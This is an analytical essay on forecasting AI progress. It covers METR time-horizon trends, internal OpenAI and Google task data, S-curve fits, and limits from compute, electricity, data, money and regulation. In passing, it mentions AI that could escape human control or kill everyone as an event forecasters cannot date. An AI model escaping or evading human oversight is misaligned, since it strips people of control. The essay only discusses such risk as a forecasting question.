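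Automatic marking can also overstate how good models are at programming. In a March 2026 note, METR concluded that many AI-written bug fixes that pass the automatic tests in SWE-bench would not be merged into the software they were meant to fix. The tests check whether the code works, but a project's maintainers also care whether others can read it and whether it fits with the rest of the code.

METR has run randomised trials that compare how long developers take to do real work with and without AI. Early-2025 models slowed experienced open-source developers down, even though time horizons had been growing exponentially for years. Later data suggest that newer models speed developers up substantially, but by February 2026 this kind of trial had become unreliable. Some developers refused to take part, or held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, so the raw results probably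 understated the benefit. Others ran several agents at once, which made it hard to say how long any one task had taken. The trials support the view that AI's usefulness in real work rose some time after benchmark performance did, but they can't show how fast it rose.

### Twelve minutes inside OpenAI

In November 2026 Naam, a technology writer, argued that data from inside AI companies contradict the forecasts. His main sources were the model card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Both provide evidence of how models perform on the companies' own work.

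Naam compared the companies' figures with the time horizons that forecasters would expect, which he calculated by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) into METR's hours. For tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, the expected horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Each ratio compares expected and internal horizons for the same models. The original *AI 2027* scenario implied horizons more than 110 times as long as either company's.

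Another comparison uses the best model from any company on 1 September. Naam's conversion gives it an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. The slower growth matters more than the size of the gap. If internal horizons are 33 times shorter but double just as fast, they are about five doublings behind, or 20 months at a four-month doubling time. If they also grow more slowly, the gap keeps widening. The table shows when an 80% horizon would reach a 40-hour working week under different assumptions. The first row uses METR's 50% horizon of about 40 hours divided by five, in line with the usual ratio between the 50% and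 80% horizons.

| 80% horizon in autumn 2026 | Doubling time | Reaches 40 hours in |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours (METR's tasks) | 4 months | 2027 |
| 12 minutes (work at OpenAI) | 4 months | 2029 |
| 12 minutes (work at OpenAI) | 7 months | 2031 |
| 12 minutes (work at OpenAI) | 12 months | 2034 |

According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to do and to check. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI has automated some parts of the company's AI research but has not significantly accelerated it from end to end.

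### What OpenAI counts as a task

A 12-minute horizon seems hard to reconcile with OpenAI's other statements. In September the company announced that it had built an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The difference is partly one of definition, since the intern works "under human direction" and OpenAI did not give a success rate.

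OpenAI's September announcement, an earlier instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026) subtitled *The view inside OpenAI*, explains how the company then measured success. Each task was a request that a member of its research organisation had made to a coding agent. An AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. It sorted tasks by an estimate of how long a human would need. METR, by contrast, writes its own instructions, times people on most of its tasks and lets the model work alone.

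In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention, so counting only unaided successes would cut the success rate on those tasks by more than half. Some interventions correct an agent that has gone wrong. Others probably supply information that the researcher forgot to include but that METR's instructions would have contained from the start.

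OpenAI's November figures also vary widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs, but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model. The odds of success were about eleven times higher for the checks. On METR's tasks, changing the odds that much takes roughly a fifteenfold difference in length, as between a one-hour task and a 15-hour one. The type of work can thus matter as much as its length, and a single horizon for "work at OpenAI" averages over very different jobs.

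Agents at OpenAI completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. Fitting METR's formula through this figure and the 80% horizon of 12 minutes gives a 50% horizon of about two hours, assuming both figures count success the same way. METR's 50% horizon is about 40 hours, roughly 20 times as long, which is a smaller ratio than at 80%. On this fit, each doubling in task length divides the odds of success by about 1.5, compared with 1.7 to 2 on METR's tasks. Success therefore falls more gradually with length at OpenAI, where agents fail at many short requests but complete a fair number of long ones.

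This pattern helps explain why researchers use agents so heavily despite a 12-minute horizon. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's customer prices. An agent that completes a three-hour task half the time can save a lot of labour if the researcher can quickly spot a failure and try again. The 80% horizon is a better guide to what a company could leave entirely unsupervised.

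### How much of the gap is real?

Naam lists three replies from critics: the ECI may be the wrong measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and some of the tasks may be impossible.

The first reply is right about the largest ratios. In May, the longest 80% horizon METR had measured was 3.1 hours. To reach 26.7 hours by 1 September, it would have had to double three times in about four months. METR's November figure of about 40 hours at 50% implies 7 to 10 hours at 80%, so Naam's conversion seems to give a horizon about three times as long as METR's measurements imply. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* gives a reason to distrust any such conversion, since the spacing of ECI scores depends on the curve that Epoch AI chose to fit. But this doesn't rule out the smaller ratios. Thirty-three times 12 minutes is 6.6 hours, which is close to what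 METR's results imply without the ECI.

Anthropic's position explains less, because the ratios of 33 and 41 already compare each company's internal results with what its own models should achieve. Faisal also names OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra among the models that had reached a horizon of a working week on METR's tasks, so a model can do well on those tasks while its developer's own researchers see much shorter horizons. Horizons on real work could still be longer inside Anthropic, but outsiders can't check because Anthropic redacted so much of METR's assessment. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress.

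The third reply is stronger than it sounds, because employees sometimes ask for things that nobody could do, perhaps because a file is missing or the idea can't work. If a fifth of all requests are impossible, no model can succeed 80% of the time, and the 80% horizon does not exist. Smaller shares still have a large effect. The table assumes that impossible requests are equally common at every length, and that each doubling in the length of a possible request divides the odds of success by 1.87, about the middle of the range for METR's tasks.

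| Share of requests that are impossible | 80% horizon shrinks by a factor of | 50% horizon shrinks by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 15% | 4.7 | 1.5 |
| 19% | 28 | 1.7 |

If about 19% of requests were impossible, that alone would explain nearly all of Naam's 33-fold gap at 80%, but very little of the gap at 50%. A model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours on METR's tasks should complete about 91% of three-hour tasks. With 19% of requests impossible, it should still complete 74%, but OpenAI's agents completed 46%. Impossible requests would explain the whole drop from 91% to 46% only if they made up half of researchers' requests.

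The task lengths may also not be directly comparable, because METR times people who are new to a project, and OpenAI's own staff might need a third as long for the same job. In that case, 12 minutes at OpenAI would correspond to 36 minutes on METR's scale, and a 33-fold gap would shrink to elevenfold. Another correction would widen the gap. METR measures a task's length from successful human attempts only, and ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

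After all these adjustments, horizons on real research work are probably still around ten times shorter than on METR's tasks, though a factor of five or 20 would also fit the evidence. At a four-month doubling time, a tenfold gap is a delay of 13 months. METR's line is therefore likely to be a year or more early as a forecast of when AI will do a week of real research work unaided.

The slower growth is harder to judge because four months is only one doubling at METR's recent pace, and OpenAI found that researchers delegated more complex tasks over the year as agents improved. If they delegated easy three-hour tasks in January and hard ones in October, the success rate on three-hour tasks could stay the same while the agents got much better. Even so, OpenAI's success rates generally rose between January and July across several ranges of difficulty. Another year of such data, with human times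 and a fixed set of tasks, would show whether the gap is widening. Until then, it is reasonable to assume that performance on real work follows METR's trend with a delay, while allowing for some chance that it improves more slowly.

### Nobody knows which height of the line matters

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, have a more basic objection. They think advanced AI could kill everyone, but they do not use trend lines to predict when. They explain why in *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?* on the book's website. They accept that a line that has been straight for many years will often stay straight for another year or two. But they argue that people usually want to know what will happen when the line reaches a certain height, rather than the height itself.

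Their example is perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word in a text. Perplexity has fallen smoothly as models have grown, but nobody could have worked out in advance which level would let a model play good chess. Developers had to train the model and test it. Similarly, nobody knows which point on any chart corresponds to an AI that could kill everyone.

Time horizons were supposed to help with this, since "a week of human work" means more to most people than a perplexity score. They do help a little, because a manager can imagine handing over a week of programming. But OpenAI's figures show that a model can have a time horizon of a working week on METR's tasks and still fail at half of the three-hour jobs that researchers at its developer give it. It is much harder to say what horizon an AI would need to take over a research department or escape human control.

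The required success rate also depends on the event being forecast. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* contrasts an autopilot, for which only the last fraction of a percent of reliability may matter, with scientific breakthroughs, for which any success may be enough. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem had to be right only once, so a forecaster watching the 80% horizon would have had little warning of it.

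Uncertainty about the threshold matters less when growth is exponential. Suppose someone thinks that AI will be able to automate AI research when its time horizon is somewhere between 100 hours and 100,000 hours. That thousandfold range is only about ten doublings. At a four-month doubling time, the earliest and latest dates are 40 months apart, and at seven months they are just under six years apart. If the trend lasts, this person can rule out many years, even without being able to pick one.

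The calculation fails if no task length, however long, is enough for the ability being forecast. An AI might complete software tasks of any length and still lack the judgement to decide which ones are worth doing, in which case task length is the wrong measure. A dangerous ability could also appear at a task length that models have already passed, because it depends more on persuasion or hacking than on long projects. *If Anyone Builds It* is therefore right that the chart can't be used to predict when a catastrophe will happen. The chart is still useful for narrower questions, such as how much of a programmer's work AI will be able to do in 18 months.

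### Estimating difficulty from first principles

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025), a former researcher at Epoch AI, proposes a different method for forecasting abilities that AI does not yet have. Erdil agrees that extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level. But tasks that AI can't do at all have no trend to extend, because a score of zero two years in a row gives no growth rate. A straight line through scores close to zero can put success centuries away.

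Forecasters then tend to assume that future AI will be a better version of the current kind. Erdil gives examples. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne expected computers to take over tasks for which a programmer could write rules covering every situation. Deep learning soon removed the need for such rules. Later in the decade, economists described AI as a machine for making cheap predictions, just before it began to write text and draw pictures. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could do, which included none of the abilities that seemed most important by 2025, such as answering questions, programming and mathematics.

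The same habit affects economic forecasts. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. He took the finding that language models could affect about 20% of tasks and assumed that only 23% of those would be worth automating, saving about 15% of their total cost. Erdil considers this reasonable for "LLMs, but better". But if later models can affect 60% of tasks, the same arithmetic gives three times the benefit. AI's effects on the wider economy were still small in late 2026, so this disagreement is not yet settled.

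Erdil's alternative starts from the human brain, which proves that the tasks people do are possible with limited resources. By his estimates, four things should be enough to match it:

- computing power of about 10^15 operations a second while the system is running
- about 10^24 operations for training, since a person lives for roughly a billion seconds by the age of 30
- as much data as a person takes in over those years
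- a learning algorithm as good as the brain's

Developers already have the first three for most tasks. What they lack is the algorithm. Evolution found one, and physical limits suggest that it used less than 10^45 operations to do so. Erdil puts the computing that people have spent on AI so far at between 10^26 and 10^30 operations, and expects the total to grow about a thousandfold by 2030. He treats every power of ten between the current total and 10^45 as equally likely to be the amount required. Starting from 10^30, there are 15 powers of ten to cover, and developers will cover three of them by 2030:

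3/(45 − 30) = 20%

He then halves this to 10% to allow for errors in his reasoning, and adds that the true chance of human-level AI by 2030 should be significantly higher. Companies can use a worse algorithm than the brain's and make up for it with more computing power.

The result depends heavily on the range. Starting from 10^26 gives 16% instead of 20%. The upper end matters more, because 10^45 is a limit on what evolution could have used, and the search may need far less. If 10^35 operations were certain to be enough, the chance would be 60%. The argument also assumes, without support, that every power of ten is equally likely. This uncertainty is much greater than the difference between a four-month and a seven-month doubling time, so Erdil's method is a poor way to set a date.

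The evolutionary argument is better for predicting which tasks AI will master early. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to improve perception and movement, but people have done science for only a few centuries and are probably not very efficient at it. Erdil therefore expected scientific reasoning to be easier to automate than some economists thought. They had treated a job's need for scientific skills as protection against language models. Eighteen months after Erdil's prediction, OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

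Erdil also asks how much data exists for a task and how expensive it is to tell a model whether it has succeeded. Both questions apply to the work on which the models METR tested did worst. An expert has to spend time scoring each test that an AI designs, so developers can't train on millions of attempts as they can with programming. If they find a cheap and reliable substitute for that expert, progress on judgement could speed up suddenly, and a trend line from earlier models would not predict it.

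## Could AI progress hit a technical wall?

People often respond to forecasts that extend the trend in AI by saying that "all exponentials eventually become S-curves." This is true, since nothing physical can keep doubling forever. AI companies could run out of chips, electricity, data, money or ideas. But a forecaster can't do much with the rule without an estimate of when growth will slow.

### Why early data can't locate the bend

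The standard S-curve is the logistic function:

h(t) = L/(1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here h is the time horizon, L is the ceiling and k is the early growth rate. The date t₀ is the inflection point, when the horizon reaches half the ceiling and is gaining hours fastest. Well before t₀, the exponential term is so large that the 1 beside it makes no difference, which leaves:

h(t) ≈ L × e^(−kt₀) × e^(kt)

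The early part of a logistic curve with ceiling L, growth rate k and inflection date t₀ is nearly exponential. Early data can determine the product L × e^(−kt₀), but not the ceiling or the inflection date separately. Doubling the ceiling and moving the inflection point one doubling time later leaves the early part of the curve almost unchanged.

The logistic curve always lies below the matching exponential by the fraction h/L, so it is 1% lower at 1% of the ceiling and 50% lower at half the ceiling. The table shows four curves that start at about five hours in November 2025 and at first double every four months.

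| Date | No ceiling | Ceiling of 40,000 hours | Ceiling of 4,000 hours | Ceiling of 400 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.9 |
| November 2026 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 36 |
| November 2027 | 320 | 317 | 296 | 178 |
| November 2028 | 2,560 | 2,410 | 1,560 | 346 |
| November 2029 | 20,500 | 13,500 | 3,350 | 392 |

In November 2026 the four curves are within 10% of one another, but METR's measurements are far less precise than that. METR (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Nobody can tell from such data whether the ceiling is ten working weeks, 20 working years or much higher. One reason METR gives for not fitting logistic curves is that small differences in the data lead to very different ceilings.

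Progress also doesn't have to follow a logistic curve, which slows down as gradually as it speeds up. It could stop suddenly, or flatten for a few years and then start again, as the density of Intel's chips did several times.

### The Wharton S-curve

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a logistic (S-shaped) curve to METR's data for 15 models, each the best available when it was released. The latest was OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from November 2025. METR had earlier tried an S-curve and found an inflection point far in the future. The new fit put it on 6 June 2025, eight months before the preprint appeared.

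In June 2025 the best models had time horizons of a little under two hours. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so one with its inflection point in that month levels off at between three and four hours.

Models had already passed that level by 9 February, the date on the preprint. METR had published its estimate for Opus 4.5 on 19 December and added GPT-5.2, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists at about 5.9 hours, on 4 February. Opus 4.6 followed on 20 February, at about 12 hours. The confidence interval for Opus 4.5 included the fitted ceiling, but the interval for Opus 4.6 started at 5.3 hours, well above it.

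The fit went wrong partly because of how it measures errors. METR fits its line on a logarithmic scale, where missing by a factor of two matters as much for a two-second horizon as for a two-hour one. The S-curve minimises squared errors in minutes, so GPT-2 and GPT-3 hardly affect it, and the eight models released from September 2024 onward determine most of its shape. The S-curve's typical error was about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential, but a curve with three adjustable parameters can fit eight points closely and still predict the ninth badly. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they tested their curves only on the data used to fit them, and that the comparison with METR's line is unfair.

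They also proposed a model with two S-curves, one for a model's basic ability and one for reasoning:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each part contributes. Because the two parts multiply, the total can look exponential even after one has levelled off. The researchers prove more generally that if several evenly spaced S-curves multiply together, growth continues until the last one passes its inflection point, but slows each time another levels off. In their fit, basic ability passed its inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning was due to pass its own in June 2026.

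The two-part model and METR's seven-month trend gave similar forecasts until about July 2026, and both were too low. By May, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos had reached at least 16 hours, the most that METR's tasks could reliably measure. Starting from Opus 4.5's five hours, the seven-month trend would have reached about nine hours by then.

The International Conference on Machine Learning included a version of the paper in its 2026 programme as *Position*. The title, previously a question about whether capabilities are increasing exponentially, is now a statement that they are not. The abstract still contains the claim that the inflection point has passed and does not mention the later models.

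These models rule out the ceiling the researchers found, but not their reason for expecting one. The researchers describe METR's forecast as a bet that breakthroughs will keep arriving, which they consider a sensible but not guaranteed extrapolation from the past decade. Whether AI is near a limit depends on what has driven its progress, which curve fitting can't show.

### Training compute and chips

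Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. Companies achieved this by buying more and better chips and running them for longer.

Training runs can't keep getting longer. On a 2025 podcast, Epoch AI researchers Sevilla and Edelman discussed why three to six months is about the practical limit. A company that waits can train on better chips with better algorithms, so a very long run may finish no earlier than a short one that started later. The company also needs time after the run to turn the model into a product. Without longer runs, Edelman expected growth in training compute to slow from fivefold a year to between 2.5-fold and threefold. She thought companies could keep up the faster pace for a couple of years by using whole data centres for a single run, but doubted that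 they would.

Both expected the largest training run of the decade to use about 10^29 operations. The largest known run at the time, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26. To reach 10^29 by the end of 2030, the largest run would have to grow a little under threefold a year, so their forecast already includes a slowdown.

Growth in chip sales has slowed too. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It grew about sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI notes that hints of a further slowdown since 2024 are not statistically significant. They may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, which had not contributed to the company's reported sales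 by July 2026. Other suppliers were still growing fast. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the Google-designed chips shipped by Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

Growth in the total stock of chips lags growth in sales. Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the stock had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that it grew only 2.6-fold in the latest year. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock should eventually grow at the same rate.

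The biggest training runs can grow faster than the industry for a while, because a few companies can take a larger share of the chips. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. But a company's share of the chips can't keep growing forever, and a company short of chips has to choose between serving its customers and training its next model. Sevilla, in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for running models appears to be growing much faster than supply.

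### Electricity

*Trends in AI Supercomputers (2025)* reports that the leading AI supercomputers had 1.6 times as many chips each year, and each chip was 1.6 times as fast, so performance grew about 2.5-fold a year. Hardware costs rose 1.9-fold a year, and power use doubled. Performance per watt therefore improved by only about 28% a year, so these supercomputers could not have grown nearly as fast without more electricity.

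The record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The largest sites now use around one gigawatt. At that rate, the largest would use about 32 gigawatts in just over four years, roughly three times New York City's peak demand. Companies may be able to spread a training run over several sites, but they would still need to obtain that much power.

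The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 projects that the world's data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from about 485 in 2025. AI accounts for roughly three quarters of the increase. The agency expects slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging to limit growth. In places such as Texas and Northern Virginia, developers have planned data centres that would need far more power than the grid can currently supply, and the agency does not expect them all to be built.

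Some industry analysts expect much faster growth. *Datacenters 2027* (Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) forecasts that developers will add about 50 gigawatts in 2027 alone. It counts more than 24 gigawatts at 40 sites in an advanced stage of construction, and most of those sites are more than half finished. The investor Brad Gerstner had guessed that developers would build about 25 gigawatts that year.

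AI's share of the agency's increase is about 390 terawatt-hours a year, or 44 gigawatts running around the clock. The agency expects AI to add in five years roughly what the analysts expect the industry to build in one. Part of the gap exists because data centres do not run at full power all the time. The rest is a real disagreement, and there are reasons to doubt both sides. The agency's scenarios underestimated solar power year after year, and the analysts' firm, SemiAnalysis, sells its data to the industry. But half-finished buildings are better evidence for 2027 than a projection based on government policies. Electricity is unlikely to stop AI progress next year, though it could slow it towards 2030. Ontiveros and colleagues think the main shortage could shift from power to chips.

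### Data

Companies have usually increased the size of their models and the amount of training text together. If compute grows fivefold a year and the increase is split evenly between the two, the amount of text has to grow about 2.2-fold (√5) each year, or more than 50-fold in five years. People don't write new text nearly fast enough to keep up with that.

Reinforcement learning partly avoids this problem because the model produces its own training data. The supply of that data depends on computing power and on how many checkable problems developers can create. Astral Codex Ten asks how long researchers can keep finding new ways to generate it.

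A shortage of data is more likely to slow progress on some kinds of work than to stop it everywhere, because the method works best where a computer can check the answer. For example, a model could keep improving at programming but hardly improve at choosing research projects.

### Money, and what a crash would do

Money has the clearest limit. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026) that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year. It spent $433 million in 2023. OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year. If Anthropic's spending kept growing fourfold a year, it would pass $1 trillion a year around the end of 2028, more than any company's revenue in 2025. If it doubled each year instead, it would reach that level in 2031.

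Investors will pay for more data centres only while they expect revenue to follow. OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning about $100 billion a year by July 2026. According to Ontiveros and colleagues, companies signed $1.3 trillion of data-centre leases in the first nine and a half months of the year. If revenue stopped growing several-fold a year, some tenants would struggle to pay and lenders would cut back on lending.

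*The Cost of Abundance* (Hunchfox, 2026) forecasts about $3.8 trillion of investment in AI between 2023 and 2030, most of it unprofitable, and a credit crunch when spending outruns revenue. One pseudonymous blogger's forecast is weak evidence that a crash is coming, but it describes a plausible aftermath, in which some data centres sell for well below what they cost to build and the AI in them continues to run.

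A crash would slow the growth of computing power but wouldn't reduce the total. When sales grow 2.5-fold a year, about 60% of the chips in use are less than a year old. If sales then stay flat because companies can't raise the money to buy more than they did the year before, the stock of chips grows by 60% in the first year instead of 150%, then by 38% and 27% in the next two. If sales instead fall by half and stay there, the stock grows by 30% in the first year.

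A funding crash would also take time to affect new models. Companies would probably finish the training runs they had started, and Sevilla and Edelman point out that a long time can pass between starting a run and releasing a product. Public models might keep improving at the old pace for a year after funding stopped. A forecaster who looked only at benchmarks would not notice the crash until well after it had happened.

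### Research ideas

Better algorithms get harder to find over time, but AI now does some of the searching. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers whether a lack of computing power for experiments will cancel out AI's help.

Davidson notes that AI had roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic without hitting that limit. This rules out the claim that extra researchers are nearly useless without extra chips, which is the strongest version of the argument and one he has seen economists endorse. The limit could still appear a little later, which he always thought more plausible.

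Some improvements may also work only in very large models. Researchers could not discover these by running more small experiments, so slower growth in training compute would slow their discovery too. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic, which is evidence against both worries for the next year or so.

### From fivefold growth to 2.5-fold

Suppose that AI progress tracks the logarithm of training compute, so that every tenfold increase in compute brings the same number of doublings in the time horizon. If growth in compute slows from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year, the pace of progress falls to:

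ln 2.5/ln 5 = 0.92/1.61 = 57%

The pace depends on the logarithm of the growth factor, so halving the factor does not halve the pace. At 57% of the original pace, a doubling time of four months becomes seven months. The table applies the same calculation to harsher limits, using the yearly gains in performance per dollar and per watt from *Trends in AI Supercomputers*.

| What happens | Yearly growth in compute | Pace of progress | Doubling time |
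|---|---|---|---|
| Growth continues as it has since 2020 | 5 times | 100% | 4 months |
| Training runs stop getting longer | 2.5 times | 57% | 7 months |
| Spending stops growing | 1.35 times | 19% | 21 months |
| Power use stops growing | 1.28 times | 15% | 26 months |

Even if spending or power stopped growing, AI would still make some progress because chips keep improving. But the slowdown would feel like a wall to anyone used to a new leading model every few months.

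The assumption leaves out improvements in algorithms. If algorithms have contributed as much as compute and keep improving at the same rate, the pace of progress falls only to 78% of its current rate, and the doubling time rises to about five months. If researchers need ever more compute to find better algorithms, the pace is closer to 57% of its current rate.

It also leaves out how companies use their chips. Li estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, because newer chips are better suited to running agents. Companies can use that capacity to let models think for longer before answering and to run more attempts during reinforcement learning.

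The two growth rates also measure different things, fivefold being the growth in the largest training runs and 2.5-fold the growth in total chip sales. Growth in chip sales fell from sixfold to 2.5-fold in 2024, but time horizons started growing faster that year and did not slow down afterwards. The delay between buying chips and releasing models may partly explain this. But a forecaster who applied the logarithmic rule to chip sales at the start of 2024 would have wrongly predicted a slowdown.

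### Are the gains from reinforcement learning a one-off?

The best argument for a coming slowdown is that companies have expanded reinforcement learning much faster than their total computing budgets since 2024 and can't keep doing so. Suppose a company devotes 1% of its training compute to reinforcement learning, then increases that amount tenfold a year while its total training compute triples each year. The share rises to 3% after one year, 11% after two and 37% after three. It would pass 100% in the fourth year, so from then on reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the total. If its benefits grow with the logarithm of the compute spent on it, they would then grow at ln 3/ln 10, or 48%, of the earlier pace.

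Matheus Popst, commenting on the Alignment Forum, suggests the whole acceleration may be temporary for this reason. Popst points out that scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise faster at least 18 months before AI coding tools were good enough to help researchers much. Something else must have caused that speedup, and companies expanding an expensive method from a very low base would explain it.

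Longer tasks make the problem worse because a model has to attempt a task many times to learn from it, and a 1,000-hour task takes far more compute per attempt than a one-hour task. If the compute per attempt rises in proportion to the task's length, a horizon that doubles every four months means each attempt needs eight times as much compute after a year. With only 2.5 times as much compute, a company could run less than a third as many attempts. It may be able to train on shorter tasks instead, but nobody knows how far the skills would carry over to longer ones.

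The tasks that remain may also be harder in kind, because companies have made the most progress where a computer can check the answer.

If the argument is right, models keep the gains they have made. Time horizons have doubled every four months since early 2024, which makes them roughly 12 times as long now as they would be if they had doubled every seven. A return to the seven-month pace would leave AI about two years ahead of the old trend.

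The timing is a problem for the argument. Edelman said in 2025 that xAI had probably spent less on the extra training for Grok 4, which was mostly reinforcement learning, than on the original training of Grok 3. The extra training could still have been a large share of the total. If it was, and other companies were in a similar position, spending on reinforcement learning should have stopped growing faster than their budgets some time in 2026. But Kinniment and colleagues estimated in November that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months.

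### New methods have replaced old ones before

The strongest reply is that people have made this argument before, about an earlier method. Until 2023, most gains came from training larger models on more text. Ge and colleagues recount that many researchers then thought capabilities were levelling off. Those researchers may have been right about the old method, but reasoning models arrived in 2024 and the overall trend sped up.

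Growth in the density of Intel's chips also restarted several times after stalling, and there are reasons to expect new methods to keep arriving in AI. Companies have a strong incentive to look for them as soon as an existing method slows, and they have more money and researchers than in 2023. AI now helps with the search. The most recent models show no sign of progress pausing between methods. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November. This was above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

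However, AI has had only one or two clear replacements since 2019, too few to show that another will always come in time. Progress in Intel's chips nearly stopped for at least three years between waves. A pause that long in AI would make any forecast for 2029 that assumes the trend continues badly wrong, even if progress later returned to its long-run average. A replacement may also never come, as the airspeed record shows.

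The reply is therefore a better argument against confident predictions of an imminent ceiling than for expecting the four-month pace to last. For the next year or two, the lack of any slowdown so far is stronger evidence than a theory about reinforcement learning. For 2029 or 2030, a forecaster should expect growth in spending to have slowed, because it can't continue at the current rate. Keeping up the pace of progress would then take a new method or much more help from AI.

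### How a wall would differ from a gradual bend

If AI progress hit a wall, it would nearly stop within a few months. In a gradual slowdown, it would continue, but each doubling would take longer than the last, or the doubling time would settle at a higher level. Most limits on inputs would cause a gradual slowdown, because spending, chip production and power supply all slow gradually, and progress depends on the logarithm of these inputs, which softens the effect further. A sudden halt would require the main training method to stop working before researchers had found another, or an investment crash much deeper than flat sales would cause. A gradual slowdown is more likely than a wall over the next few years because so many data centres are already under construction for 2027.

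On METR's logarithmic chart, a wall would appear as a horizontal line and a bend as a shallower slope. The table shows how long each would take to stand out, starting from a horizon of 40 hours.

| Time since the change | Doubling every four months | Bend to seven months | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 113 hours | 72 hours | 40 hours |
| 12 months | 320 hours | 131 hours | 40 hours |
| 24 months | 2,560 hours | 431 hours | 40 hours |

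METR's estimate for one model can easily be off by a factor of two or three. A wall would therefore be clear after about a year, when the best models would be below the trend by a factor of eight. After a year of a bend, they would be below it by a factor of only 2.4, so confirming the bend might take closer to two years. Measuring several models would shorten both waits somewhat.

The figures for 2026 show how easily a forecaster could see a change in the trend that isn't there, or miss a real one. The longest time horizon rose from about five hours in November 2025 to about 12 in February 2026 and about 40 in November 2026. If these estimates are exact, the horizon doubled about every two months until February and about every five months after that. But if the true figure for February was eight hours, which is well within the confidence interval for Opus 4.6, it doubled about every four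 months throughout.

A chart can also flatten because the test has run out of hard tasks. METR could say only that the early version of Mythos had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. A forecaster who plotted every later model at 16 hours would see a plateau even if the models were still improving. A real wall should appear on several tests at once, including new ones that the best models still mostly fail.

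Data on inputs can help identify the cause of a slowdown. If time horizons level off while companies are still buying more chips every quarter, the training methods are probably reaching their limits, and a new idea could restart progress quickly. If chip sales and spending fall first, the cause is a shortage of money or hardware, and progress will probably stay slow until investment recovers. Companies report these figures quarterly, often long before they release the models trained on the new chips.

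## Could regulation, a voluntary slowdown or a war break the trend?

Governments and companies can slow AI on purpose, and a war could slow it unintentionally. The effect on a forecast depends on whether progress is delayed once or continues at a slower rate. A one-time delay moves the trend line to the right without changing its slope, so every later model arrives late by the same amount. A lower growth rate is a break in the trend. It makes the line less steep, so progress falls further behind the forecast for as long as the lower rate lasts.

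If the time horizon doubles every D months and progress stops for d months, the horizon at any later date is smaller than it would have been by a factor of:

2^(d/D)

Six weeks is 1.38 months, so at a four-month doubling time the factor is 2^(1.38/4), or 1.27. The table compares this delay with a lasting rise in the doubling time from four months to five, starting from 40 hours in November 2026.

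| Months later | No change | One six-week delay | Doubling time of five months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 320 hours | 250 hours | 210 hours |
| 24 | 2,560 hours | 2,000 hours | 1,100 hours |
| 36 | 20,500 hours | 16,100 hours | 5,900 hours |

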